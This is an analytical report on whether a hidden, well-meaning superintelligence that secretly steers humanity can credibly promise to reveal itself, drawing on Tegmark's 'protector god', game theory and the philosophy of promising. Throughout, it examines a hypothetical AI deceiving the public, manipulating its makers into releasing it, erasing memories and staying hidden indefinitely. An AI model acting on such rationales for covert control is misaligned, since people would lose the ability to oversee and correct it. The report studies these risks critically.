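# Can a Hidden Superintelligence Credibly Promise to Reveal Itself?

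## A hidden superintelligence that promises to reveal itself

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. In this report, a "guardian" is a superintelligence that secretly steers human affairs toward what it believes is good for humanity and has promised to reveal itself later. Nobody can force a guardian to keep that promise. The remaining questions are whether anyone has good reason to rely on it, and whether making it gives the guardian a stronger justification for acting in secret until then.

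The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) described the secrecy half of this scenario in detail in *Life 3.0*. His "protector god" is an AI, close to omniscient and omnipotent, that makes people happier only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their own lives. It hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) lists it among Tegmark's twelve possible futures. Tegmark's examples are interventions that nobody would recognize as interventions. Had the AI existed in the 1930s, it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It might prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, or give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep.

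In Tegmark's account, the protector god hides mainly for the sake of human happiness, not its own safety. He compares it with a "benevolent dictator", an AI that runs society openly and provides food, shelter and safety flawlessly. The protector god tries to meet a need higher in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, the sense that one's life has meaning and purpose. Tegmark holds that people are happier overall if they believe they are free, and a visible overseer would presumably undermine that belief.

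In Tegmark's account, the hidden AI has to let some preventable suffering happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal its existence. He compares it with the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who know of German submarine attacks in advance but act on only a fraction of the warnings. People also live with worse technology than the AI has discovered, since it can pass on only what they could understand and reinvent from hints. It may even hold back human research so that it stays far enough ahead to avoid detection.

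Tegmark gives his protector god no end date. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed an end date for an AI that does not hide. His "AI Nanny" would be mildly superhuman, with worldwide surveillance and a vast force of robots, and would keep dangerous technology in check while people worked out what they wanted from more powerful AI. It would have a mandate to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel chose the metaphor because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves, and he assumes that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. Tegmark remarks that the two ideas are similar, except that the protector god hides.

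The makers of a hidden guardian would share Goertzel's reason for wanting an end, and secrecy would give them others. Allowing preventable deaths to protect the guardian's cover is easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent policy. Secrecy also makes the guardian's mistakes harder to correct. Goertzel wanted his nanny to stay open to thoughtful people who suspected that it was misreading its goals, but hardly anyone can send corrections to an overseer they have never heard of. So the makers might well insist on a sunset, a date or condition at which the concealment is supposed to end.

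### The running case

Suppose that a small team builds a guardian and launches it in secret. Before the launch, the guardian promises the team that it will reveal its existence, record and powers to everyone after 50 years. The team would not have launched it without this promise. Within a few years, the guardian is stronger than all governments combined, and nobody can compel it to do anything. Suppose also that the guardian means well.

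Nobody outside the team has heard the promise, which raises the question of who has received it. The problem is worse in Tegmark's own origin story for the protector god. A fictional team, the Omegas, cede control to an AI named Prometheus, which eventually hides and erases people's knowledge that it exists. In the running case, the team keep their memories, at least at first.

### What would count as revealing itself

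The team takes disclosure to mean that the guardian reveals four things in a form people can check: that it exists, what it has done, what it can do now, and why it acted as it did. The promise covers only the first three, but the reasons belong with them because otherwise nobody could tell whether the secrecy had served its purpose or whether to expect more of it. A guardian that left out any of the four could still plausibly claim to have kept its word.

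If a guardian AI promises to reveal its existence, the disclosure has to be checkable and lasting. Otherwise, it could technically keep its promise by posting a true message on an obscure website in year 50, saying that it has guided humanity for half a century. In a world like Tegmark's, where people already argue over whether such an AI exists, people would treat the message as another unproven claim and life would carry on as before. The AI could also give everyone proof and then erase their memory of it a day later, which would be easy for an AI able to do what Prometheus does.

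The guardian's record is harder to verify than its existence or power, which it could demonstrate by doing something in public that no human institution can do. A guardian could publish a long and accurate list of the wars it averted and leave out the people it let die to protect its cover. Historians could test each entry against archives, to the extent that the archives survive and the guardian has not tampered with them, but they have no comparable way to test for omissions, and no demonstration can show that the list is complete. Of the four parts, the record is probably the one where a guardian could most easily satisfy the wording of the promise while defeating its purpose.

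Its present powers matter because they affect whether people could stop it. If people learn that a guardian exists and what it did in the past, but not that its machines are now in every building and bloodstream, they might spend years debating whether to let it continue, wrongly believing that the decision is theirs.

### Disclosure without giving up power

None of this requires the guardian to step down. If it discloses everything and keeps all its powers, the result looks a lot like Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, which Conn summarises as a world where everybody knows that the AI runs society. Most people in that scenario approve of the arrangement, though the people in the running case might not.

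The guardian could also give up control without revealing itself. In year 50 it could dismantle itself and leave no trace, and humanity would be free of it without ever knowing it had existed. Or it could hand over to an equally hidden successor. Goertzel's 200-year mandate concerns control, so a secret handover to a cleverer AI would satisfy its wording.

Revealing itself might even make the guardian more powerful. In Tegmark's account, the need to stay hidden is one of the few limits on a protector god, which can release only technology that people could have invented themselves, whereas a benevolent dictator can deploy everything it invents. Tegmark does not draw the inference, but disclosure would seem to lift this restriction while giving the public knowledge and no new means of control. Anyone who also wants the guardian to give up power in year 50 would need it to promise that separately.

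### A date or a condition

The team asked for 50 years, but they could have asked for disclosure "when humanity is ready". Discussions of Goertzel's nanny include both kinds of sunset, a fixed date and a condition. *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, mentions delays until a predetermined time, delays until predetermined conditions are met, and permanent delays. Goertzel's 2011 essay sets a date. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a delay until humanity better understands how to make the transition to far more intelligent AI go well.

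Anyone who knows about the promise can tell whether a fixed date has passed, but nobody can know in advance what year 50 will be like. Goertzel calls his own 200 years a "somewhat arbitrary number". If people solve the hard problems after 20 years, they have to wait out the other 180, and he recommends patience. If they still haven't solved them after 200, he suggests relaunching the nanny for a couple of hundred more years, or relaunching it with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control, which the nanny itself might have thought up. People could at least see that extension happen. In the running case, only the guardian is in a position to extend the term, and it could do so by staying silent when the date arrives.

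Tying the revelation to a condition avoids the arbitrary number, but someone has to judge whether the condition has been met. "When humanity is ready" has no agreed meaning, and the guardian would decide whether people were ready. It would also be judging something it influences, since an AI that holds back human research to avoid detection affects how ready people are. The team could pick something more measurable, such as the year in which the last nuclear weapon is dismantled. Everyone could then observe that the condition had been met, but hardly anyone would know that it was supposed to trigger anything.

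Many real promises would combine a date with a condition, such as "in 50 years, unless disclosure would cause a catastrophe". The guardian would then judge whether the exception applies. Even without an exception, a well-meaning guardian may be tempted to postpone. The running case uses a plain date because this gives the promise its best chance of being credible, since in year 50 there will be a fact about whether the guardian kept its word.

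### What makes a promise credible

The guardian could be entirely sincere in year 0 and still give the team little reason to expect it to reveal itself in year 50. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for this problem.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define a commitment as a pledge to do, or not to do, something in the future. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use a stricter definition, under which an actor makes a commitment by binding itself so that backing out would be impossible or carry a heavy penalty. The guardian has made a commitment under the first definition but not under the second, because it has not yet bound itself.

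Both works define a commitment as credible when others believe that the actor will carry it out. That standard is too weak for a superintelligence, which could presumably persuade the team of almost anything. For the running case, it makes more sense to require that the team have *good reason* to expect the superintelligence to keep its promise when the time comes.

Patell and Guest take the standard answer to what counts as a good reason from the game theorist Reinhard Selten: it must be rational to keep the pledge when it falls due. The older notion of equilibrium was defective because it allowed a player's plan to include a move the player would never want to make, as long as the game never reached the point where the move came up. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* explains that Selten introduced perfect equilibrium to exclude such plans.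 Academia Europaea's *Reinhard Selten* describes the effect as removing threats that are not credible, and the same check works on promises.

Some invented payoffs show how the test applies to the guardian. If the team never launch, both sides get 0. If they launch and the guardian discloses in year 50, both get 2. If they launch and it stays hidden for good, the team get −1 and the guardian, by its own well-meaning judgment, gets 3. In year 50 the guardian would therefore stay hidden, since it prefers 3 to 2. The team foresee this in year 0 and do not launch, so both sides get 0, although both would have preferred a launch followed by disclosure. The guardian, too, is worse off because it cannot make its promise believable. If the 3 were a 1, the guardian would disclose because it wanted to, and the promise would hardly matter. Patell and Guest add that in practice people may believe a commitment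 that fails this test, even on reflection. Failing the test therefore does not settle whether the team will believe the promise, but it removes their strongest reason to do so.

The guardian's promise is what economists call cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". The guardian loses nothing by making the promise, it binds nobody, and the team cannot verify it in year 0. Farrell and Rabin argue that such talk can still be informative. In their first example, Sally tells an employer whether her ability is high or low. The demanding job gives her a payoff of 2 if her ability is high and 0 if it is low, while the undemanding job gives her 0 if it is high and 1 if it is low. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. Farrell and Rabin then change one payoff, so that a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from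 the demanding job. She now claims high ability whether or not she has it, so her claim carries no information.

The guardian looks more like the second Sally. Whether it meant to disclose or to hide forever, it would want the team to believe its promise and launch it. Wolitzky (2024) states the general result in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that cheap talk gives the listener no information if the speaker wants the same action from the listener in every case.

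For talk about one's own future actions, Farrell and Rabin add a further test. A message is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to follow through. If two friends want to eat together, "I'm going to Eatery 2" is self-committing, because the friend who believes it will be there. The guardian's promise seems to fail this test, because the team's belief affects their launch in year 0 but not the guardian's choice half a century later. Farrell and Rabin do note that people lie less than the theory predicts, but extending that finding to a guardian would take a separate argument.

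Promises between humans are usually backed by enforcement, reputation or shared interest. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) discusses the first two for rulers, who can make their commitments believable by setting a precedent of responsible behaviour or by being bound by rules that leave them no leeway. Outside enforcement is impossible in the running case because no court or army could hold the guardian to anything, so the guardian would have to constrain itself.

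Reputation is hardly a better way to make the promise credible. Patell and Guest describe two ways it can work. A good track record makes others more inclined to believe a promise, and fear of damaging its reputation gives the promiser a reason to keep it. They point out that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which requires later occasions to do so. The guardian makes one large promise, due on a single date. It has no public record because its method depends on having none, and if it breaks its promise in year 50, only the surviving members of the team would know.

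Shared interest is the only remaining source of credibility in the running case, since the guardian means well by stipulation. If it also wanted what the team want from disclosure, it would be in the first Sally's position, and the team could take it at its word. They cannot learn this from the promise, because a guardian with different priorities would have said the same thing. A guardian can also mean well without wanting to disclose itself. Tegmark's protector god, for example, means well but hides because it judges that people are happier not knowing.

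## Who could receive the promise and how they could judge it

Nobody can tell the public about the guardian's promise without revealing that the guardian exists. If the guardian announced in year 0 that it would reveal itself in year 50, the announcement would reveal it 50 years early. An anonymous message would not solve this problem, because anyone who believed it would know there was a guardian, and anyone who didn't would have nothing to rely on.

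So the guardian has to make its promise to a smaller audience, or to nobody. The choice matters because a promise normally involves two parties. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), held that a promise gives its recipient, the promisee, a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over one part of what the promisor does. The promisee can insist that the promisor keep the promise or release the promisor from it. Someone could hardly use that authority without knowing they had it, which is a good reason to think that a promise needs uptake, meaning that the promisee has to hear it and understand it as a promise. Philosophers disagree about whether the promisee must also accept it, but the team in the running case demanded the promise, so they satisfy either view.

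A vow doesn't need a human audience. Thomas Aquinas treated a vow as a promise to God, and thought that saying it aloud or having witnesses merely confirmed it. *Promising's Neglected Siblings* (2019) groups vows and oaths with promises because they also create moral obligations, but holds that they have a different structure. A private plan is weaker than a vow or a promise, because a guardian that had only planned to reveal itself in year 50 could change its mind without breaking its word to anyone.

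### The makers

The team are promisees on any of these views. Liberman (2020) lists some features of an ordinary promise: the promisee wants and expects the promised thing, the promisor intends to bind herself, and breaking the promise would do harm. The running case has all of them if the guardian was sincere.

However, a promise can concern the public without being made to them. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, gives the example of promising someone to water her petunias. The promisor owes this duty to the owner, not the plants, so she is the one with a complaint if they go unwatered. Similarly, if a guardian promises perhaps a dozen engineers that it will reveal itself to the public, and then stays hidden forever, it breaks its word only to the engineers. It may well wrong everybody else by deceiving them, but it would do that even if it had promised nothing.

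This also means that the team can release the guardian from its promise. They could tell it in year 30 that it need never reveal itself, and the promise would lapse without the public having any say. A guardian that wanted to stay hidden might ask them to do this. Muñoz discusses a similar case, in which someone has promised a friend a lift from the airport and knows that the friend would happily find another way home if asked. He argues that this promise gives no reason to drive to the airport, only a reason not to leave the friend stranded without asking first. A superintelligence that could easily persuade the team to release it would be in much the same position. Its promise would only commit it to either revealing itself or getting the team's release first.

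Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks Muñoz is wrong about the airport. The duty disappears only if the promisor actually asks to be released and the request is granted. Until then it is an ordinary duty that a decent person would take seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* calls it a truism that consent waives a right only when it is informed, voluntary and competent, so a release that the guardian got by manipulating the team would not count. That would restrain a guardian that cared whether its release was valid, but the team would struggle to tell honest persuasion from manipulation by something that knows so much more than they do.

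The team might be able to give up its power to release the guardian. Muñoz mentions two cases from the philosopher Daniel Kading (1960) in which a promisee lacks this power. In one, the promisee has promised the promisor not to grant a release. This looks useless here, because the guardian could release the team from that promise and then ask again. In the other, the promisee has transferred the right of release to a third party. If the team transferred it to the public, the guardian could get a release only by telling the public what it wanted to be released from, which would reveal the guardian's existence. It is unclear whether people can acquire such a right without knowing about it. If they can, the transfer would prevent the team from releasing the guardian, but it wouldn't stop the guardian from breaking its promise.

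### Confidants chosen after the launch

The guardian might later tell a few more people the secret, perhaps to replace team members as they die. If it repeated its promise to them, they would be promisees, with the standing to complain if the guardian broke the promise and the power to release it from its obligation.

Later confidants would be in a worse position than the team to judge the promise. The team built the guardian and could study it before launch, while a confidant recruited in year 20 knows only what the guardian chooses to show. The guardian also selects its confidants, and would presumably favour people who can keep quiet and who tend to agree with it. A succession of confidants could, however, make sure that somebody alive in year 50 still knows the promised date.

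### A public that approved the scheme beforehand

People might instead vote to build a guardian that would work in secret and reveal itself after 50 years. This would give the promise a very large audience, whether or not the vote made the secrecy legitimate.

The guardian does not exist when the public votes, so its makers have to make the promise. They can promise to build a guardian that will disclose itself, but they will not make the decision in year 50. For the guardian to make the promise itself, someone would have to switch it on and let it address the public before it went into hiding. The public would then be promisees in the full sense, but they would also know that a guardian had existed. Only what it was doing and whether it was still running would stay secret. To hide the guardian's existence as well, the scheme must leave the public guessing whether anyone launched one, and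 they can have heard at most what a guardian would promise if there were one.

Most people alive in year 50 would not have voted, because anyone under about 68 would have been too young or not yet born. They could read about the promise, but it is open to dispute whether they inherit the voters' claim to have it kept.

### The public afterwards

In the running case, the public first hear of the promise in year 50, when the guardian keeps it and there is nothing left to rely on. In relation to the public, it was at most a vow, and possibly only a plan, even if it was a promise to the team. The guardian could then make new promises, such as never to hide again. These would be ordinary promises to the public, and billions of people could watch for a breach.

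### Whether a guardian can bind itself alone

Suppose instead that no team extracted the promise, and the guardian privately vowed to itself to come out of hiding in year 50. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found it "very odd" to think that a secret vow to oneself creates any obligation. Nobody would have a right to hold the guardian to its vow, and it could break the vow without risking legal, moral or social censure.

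Thomas Hobbes had given a more general argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued, roughly, that civil law never binds a sovereign, because the sovereign can free himself whenever he likes by repealing any law that gets in his way, and "he is free, that can be free when he will". Hobbes concluded that nobody can be bound to himself alone, because whoever can bind can also release. A guardian that has no human promisee, sets its own rules and has no power above it fits his description of the sovereign better than most real sovereigns did.

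The modern version comes from the philosopher Marcus Singer (1959), whose argument Muñoz sets out as three claims:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A.
3. Nobody can release himself from an obligation.

If A and B are the same person, the claims conflict, because one could release oneself from a duty to oneself, and the last claim rules that out. Singer inferred that there are no duties to oneself, and that a "promise to oneself" only expresses a settled determination to do something. On his view, the solitary guardian has only decided to reveal itself, and it may change its mind.

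Muñoz rejects the last claim. He borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's reply to Hobbes, that a sovereign who can repeal a law is still subject to it until he does. Muñoz's own example is that I may ride my neighbour Carol's bicycle if I ask and she agrees, but this does not mean I may ride it without asking. Similarly, the guardian's vow could be a real obligation until the guardian releases itself, even though it has the power to do so.

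This helps less than it seems to, because Muñoz concedes that a duty to oneself gives no reason to comply with it. He relies on a principle he calls Stability, which says that a reason against doing something cannot depend for its force on the agent's not doing it. When someone decides to do what a duty to herself forbids, her decision counts as consent, and the duty goes away. If the guardian decides in year 50 to stay hidden, it consents to staying hidden, so its vow binds it only until it decides to break it.

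Schaab argues that a duty like that would not be a duty. Blaming someone for failing in a duty assumes that she had conclusive reason to fulfil it. He imagines a painter, Francis, who destroys his masterpiece because his brother sneers at it, and who later blames himself. His self-blame makes no sense if destroying the painting cancelled the duty to preserve it. So Schaab thinks any duties to oneself must give reasons, and he argues that they can, because releasing oneself from them is harder than Muñoz allows.

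Schaab describes two accounts of what makes it hard to release oneself from a duty to oneself. On Yuliya Kanygina's account, self-release requires reflective endorsement. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from the duty not to harm himself, but a leading scientist who does the same after careful thought has. On Schaab's own account, the release must come from the perspective that gave rise to the duty. Someone who owes it to himself *as a philosopher* to finish a paper cannot release himself from that duty just because he wants to play video games, since that desire is not available to him as a philosopher.

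None of these philosophers is writing about AI, and their two accounts have different implications for the guardian. Kanygina's condition stops people who are hasty or weak-willed from releasing themselves. It probably wouldn't stop the guardian, which is more like the scientist and would presumably deliberate even more carefully before releasing itself. Schaab's condition might rule out some reasons for release. If the guardian made its vow out of respect for people's claim to know who is running their affairs, then "they are happier not knowing" looks like the wrong sort of reason, while "disclosure this year would start a war" might be the right sort. But the guardian would also judge which perspective it had vowed from.

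Paul Schofield, the main critic of duties that one can waive at will, compares a person under such a duty to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. He thinks we can owe things to our past and future selves because we cannot now take up their perspective to grant the release. On this view, the guardian of year 50 might owe disclosure to the guardian of year 0, which no longer exists to release it. Schaab objects that the past self could have waived the duty only before there was anyone for it to bind, so the power of release looks empty. An AI might avoid that difficulty by saving a copy of itself in year 0 and consulting it in year 50. The earlier self could then release the later one, the reverse of a case Schaab imagines in which a time traveller meets an earlier self and releases it. The saved copy would be the best available judge of what the vow meant, but it would depend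 on the later guardian for an account of the 50 years since.

### When the last promisee dies

If the team were in their thirties at launch, a few may still be alive in year 50. With a longer sunset, or bad luck, nobody who heard the promise will be alive when it is due.

In Kading's best-known case, A promises B to do something after B's death. B can then no longer release A, but it still seems that A ought to keep the promise. As Muñoz reports, Singer (1963) replied that we would not say a dead promisee has a right, that somebody else might hold the power of release, and that B could have released A while still alive. Muñoz is not persuaded that the dead have no rights, and he considers the other two replies irrelevant. Singer also denied that B's death was a problem for his own argument. In a passage that Schaab quotes, he explains that a right-holder need not always be able to release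 someone, as long as the idea of a release is not self-contradictory.

If Kading is right, the promise remains more than a private vow after the team dies, and it becomes harder to escape. The guardian could have asked for a release in year 10, but by year 50 nobody is left to ask. The same should apply to the memory-wiping in Tegmark's story of the Omegas. Muñoz adds people who are asleep, gagged or out of reach to the list of promisees who cannot release anyone, and people who have forgotten the promise seem to belong with them. A guardian that erased the team's memories would then still owe them the disclosure. If instead the dead have no rights and nobody inherits the rights they had, the guardian has at best a duty to itself, and Hobbes's objection applies again.

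Even if the promise becomes more binding when the last promisee dies, as one view holds, no one is then left who would notice if the guardian broke it.

### Why a broken promise would hide itself

Hobbes also thought that whoever performs first under an agreement has no assurance that the other side will follow, unless some power can force both to comply. The team performed first, by launching. Reputation can replace such a power only if someone finds out about a breach.

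Give reputation its best chance and suppose that the date is public knowledge. Say the voters approved the scheme, but nobody outside the project knows whether the launch went ahead. An outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a guardian exists and, if it does, an 80% chance that it will keep its word. These numbers are invented, but they show how the problem works. Before the date there are three possibilities:

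- There is a guardian and it reveals itself: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.
- There is a guardian and it stays silent: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02.
- There is no guardian, and so nothing happens: 0.90.

Year 50 passes without a revelation. This rules out the first possibility and leaves a total probability of 0.92, of which the silent guardian makes up 0.02. The outsider's probability that there is a guardian should therefore fall from 10% to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. She concludes that the launch probably never happened, and she would conclude the same if a guardian existed and had broken its promise.

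The effect gets stronger the more she trusted it:

| Chance she gave to its keeping its word | Her belief in a guardian after the silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0% |

If the guardian stays silent past its year-50 deadline, someone who had complete faith in its honesty becomes certain that it doesn't exist, while someone who expected it to lie learns nothing. A good reputation therefore makes a broken promise harder to detect. It also helps the guardian stay hidden, since fewer people will be looking for it in year 51 than in year 49.

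The calculation assumes that a silent guardian leaves no other traces, and its result depends on the outsider's initial doubt. The team know that they launched a guardian, so silence tells them that it has either broken its word or stopped working. They could go public, but the outsider now puts the odds at 45 to 1 against there being a guardian. Their testimony would have to be 45 times as likely in a world with a guardian as in a world without one just to bring her to even odds. An elderly team's claim to have secretly built the ruler of the world may not be strong enough evidence, and a guardian that was still working could make sure that it wasn't.

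The running case is less favourable than the one above. The public don't know the date, so its passing doesn't change their beliefs.

The public would eventually notice one kind of breach, a late revelation. A guardian that revealed itself in year 60 with an honest record would have to admit that it was ten years late. That would damage its reputation, while staying hidden for good would not. So once the guardian has missed its date, concern for its reputation gives it a reason to stay hidden.

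### Reasons that people cannot see

If nobody can check up on the guardian afterwards, people must rely on how well they can judge it beforehand. In year 0, the team might reason that because they can't think of a good reason for a well-meaning guardian to break this promise, it probably won't. Philosophers of religion have argued at length over an inference of the same form.

A familiar argument against the existence of God is that nobody can find a justification for some terrible suffering, so there probably isn't one, and so there is probably no God who allows it. "Sceptical theists" reject the step from "we can't see a reason" to "there is no reason", which philosophers call the noseeum inference. The Secular Frontier's *Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* (2014) explains their reasoning. They argue that we do not know how complete our knowledge is of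 goods, evils and how they depend on one another, so we cannot put any probability on the claim that God has no justifying reason, "neither high, nor low, nor middling".

Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, turned this reasoning against sceptical theists. If our failure to find a reason for God to permit suffering is no evidence that he has none, then our failure to find a reason for him to lie to us is no evidence that he has none either, and for all we know God's word is a lie. Sceptical theists would have to abandon their answer to the problem of suffering or accept that nobody knows anything supported only by God's word.

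Wielenberg's subject is what God asserts, not what an AI promises, but the argument carries over fairly easily:

1. The guardian understands far better than people do what is good, what is bad, and what leads to what.
2. So there may be good reasons to break the promise that people are unable to think of, and people cannot tell how likely such reasons are.
3. So the fact that people can't think of a good reason is no evidence that the guardian will not have one.
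4. A guardian that acts for the best will break its promise if it has a good enough reason.
5. So people cannot say how likely it is to keep its promise.

If this is right, the outsider had no basis for assigning 80%. She could have chosen any number, and depending on her choice, her belief in a guardian after the silence could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

Not all of the published defences of sceptical theism help the guardian. Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson, quoted in The Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013), say that God would tell us only the truth, *other things being equal*. They argue that sceptical theism allows this judgment but forbids judgments about what God would do all things considered. But the team need an all-things-considered judgment, because they want to know what the guardian will do in year 50, when other things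 may not be equal. One could also say that God would prevent suffering, other things being equal, and he evidently doesn't always do so. The Secular Frontier objects that it looks inconsistent and partisan to be sceptical about God's reasons for allowing evil but confident about his reasons for telling the truth.

Segal's *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) replies that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the sceptical theists' own argument against the noseeum inference, so they can keep theirs and reject his. This may rescue them from the dilemma, but it helps the team less, because the team has no theology to defend and only wants to know whether the guardian might have reasons they can't see. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* answers both replies and adds two similar arguments for Wielenberg's conclusion.

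People built the guardian, and the team can examine its design and test it before launch, which nobody can do with God. This gives the team evidence about its behaviour that does not depend on guessing its reasons. People trust surgeons with good records even when they can't follow the surgeons' reasoning, and a record of kept promises in tests would also be some evidence that the guardian will keep its word. But no test can reproduce year 50, when the guardian is stronger than everyone else and nobody would notice a breach. The team could also try to build a guardian that keeps its word even when it sees a better outcome in breaking it. If the team succeeded, the fourth premise would be false.

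However, believers take God to be perfectly good. The running case stipulates that the guardian means well, but a real team would have to establish this, and a guardian with bad values would have bad reasons to stay hidden as well as good ones. The team also can't easily dismiss the idea of a good reason for deceiving people as far-fetched, because they accepted one when they launched a guardian that deceives the entire public for 50 years.

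Finally, Wielenberg has to appeal to reasons that nobody can see, because believers deny that God has any visible reason to lie. In the guardian's case, the team can already name a reason that could lead even a sincere and well-meaning guardian to break its promise. Tegmark's protector god stays hidden because people are happier when they believe that they are free, and that will presumably be as true in year 50 as in year 0. The argument's conclusion, that people cannot say how likely the guardian is to keep its word, may therefore be too favorable to the guardian.

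## Why a sincere promise may not be kept when the date comes

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when the planner makes it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Nothing unexpected has to happen in between. Economists have described two ways this can happen. The planner's preferences may change as the date approaches, or they may stay fixed but the planner has already received the plan's benefits and only its disadvantages remain. A guardian could have either problem, but the second is much harder to prevent by design.

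### Preferences that change as the date approaches

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether someone who plans his spending for the years ahead will stick to the plan if he is free to reconsider it. Usually he won't, even if his income and desires turn out as he expected, because of the way he discounts the future. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. A person might care about it because it is his birthday, and that reason stays the same whenever he thinks about it. He might also care less about it because it is months away, but that reason weakens as September gets closer.

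Strotz proves that, in his model, a person who keeps reconsidering his plan will stick to it only if he discounts at a constant rate, meaning that each extra year of delay reduces the weight he gives a pleasure by the same proportion. He sees no particular reason why people should discount this way, and supposes that most of us are born overvaluing the near future. We then plan to do unpleasant tasks later but keep putting them off until tomorrow, which he calls the "mañana effect".

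An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a guardian. Suppose it gives full weight to the current year's effects and half weight to all later ones. Disclosure does 10 units of harm in the year it happens and brings 15 units of benefit afterwards. In year 0, both get half weight, so disclosing in year 50 scores 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, and the guardian sincerely plans to do it. In year 50, the harm gets full weight, and the score falls to 7.5 − 10 = −2.5. Disclosing in year 51 still scores 2.5, so the guardian postpones it by a year. In year 51, it makes the same calculation and postpones again.

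The team could probably avoid this by building a guardian that discounts at a constant rate, or not at all. A guardian that noticed this flaw in itself in year 0 would also have a reason to help the team, because it would want to stop its later self from breaking the promise. Strotz describes two things people do when they foresee that they will disobey their own plans. They can "precommit", by removing the later choice or arranging a penalty for it, or they can settle for the best plan that they will follow.

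### A benefit already collected

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a government that picks the best available action at every moment can still end up with a worse result than one that follows a rule. The paper assumes a fixed objective that everyone agrees on, and policymakers who consider the entire future and know what their actions will do and when, so neither changing preferences nor short-sightedness explains the result. It happens because people act today partly on what they expect the government to do later, and after they have acted, the government has no reason to care about that effect.

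Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams there, and if people believed it, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy. People know this, so they build houses there, and the army engineers then build the dams. Patents raise the same problem. An inventor works for years because the government promises exclusive rights, but once the invention exists, everyone else would gain if the government let them copy it.

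Kydland and Prescott model this with two periods. People take actions x₁ in the first, and the government chooses policy π₂ in the second. The best overall plan accounts for how expecting π₂ changes x₁. By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so a government that chooses afresh ignores that effect. Its choice matches the original plan only if expecting π₂ doesn't change x₁ or if changes in x₁ don't affect the objective. In a later chapter on taxation, Kydland and Prescott note that this happens even without uncertainty. A government that recalculates the best tax plan after the first period, taking past decisions as given, arrives at a different plan.

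The paper does not discuss AI, but the guardian's promise fits its model well. The team's decision to launch is x₁, and the guardian's decision about disclosure is π₂. The team launches only because it expects disclosure, so the effect of π₂ on x₁ is far from zero, and without a launch the guardian can do nothing. By year 50, nobody can undo the launch. The guardian can then conclude that disclosure has only disadvantages, without any flaw in its discounting or change in its goals.

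A government that grants patents has a reason to keep its promises that the guardian lacks. The government wants inventors to keep inventing, and cancelling one patent would discourage later inventions. The guardian only needs to be launched once, so it has no later launches to put at risk by breaking its promise.

### The launch game

Larger numbers in the earlier launch example show how much the guardian loses when it cannot make its promise believable, and how confident the team would need to be to launch anyway. The payoffs are again invented:

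| Outcome | Guardian | Team |
|---|---|---|
| No launch | 0 | 0 |
| Launch, then disclosure | 100 | 60 |
| Launch, then permanent hiding | 110 | −20 |

As before, the team reason backwards from year 50. The guardian would stay hidden then, so they refuse to launch and both sides get 0. The guardian loses the 100 it would have received for revealing itself, because it could not give up the option of staying hidden, which was worth only 10 more.

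Kydland and Prescott find the same sort of waste in monetary policy. In their model, unemployment is

u = u* + λ(expected inflation − actual inflation),

where u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive number. A government can push unemployment below u* only by creating more inflation than people expect. But people know that it is tempted to do this, so they expect high inflation and they get it. The bracket is then zero and unemployment stays at u*. The government's freedom to surprise people has produced inflation and no jobs. They suggest that a majority of workers might sensibly choose a constitution that stops them from seizing the wealth of capitalists, who would save more as a result. For the same reason, the guardian would gladly let the team take away its option to hide, if anyone knew how to do it.

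A guardian able to solve this game in year 0 would know it was going to stay hidden, so it could hardly promise disclosure sincerely. An honest guardian would have to tell the team that it couldn't make the promise, and the team would not launch it. A sincere promise therefore requires something that this version of the game leaves out. The guardian may be unsure what it will prefer in year 50, it may be wrongly confident that it will prefer disclosure, or its aims may change in the meantime.

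The team can't be sure what the superintelligence will prefer either. If they put the chance of disclosure at p, a launch is worth 60p − 20(1 − p) to them, or 80p − 20, which is positive if p is above 25%. At 50% the launch is worth 20, and at 10% it is worth −12.

The low threshold of 25% depends heavily on the −20, which treats permanent secret rule as a fairly mild loss. If the team rates that outcome at −600, it needs to be about 91% confident that the guardian will disclose itself. Passing the threshold also doesn't mean that disclosure is likely. On the original numbers, a team that puts the chance of disclosure at 30% should launch, even though the guardian will probably never reveal itself publicly.

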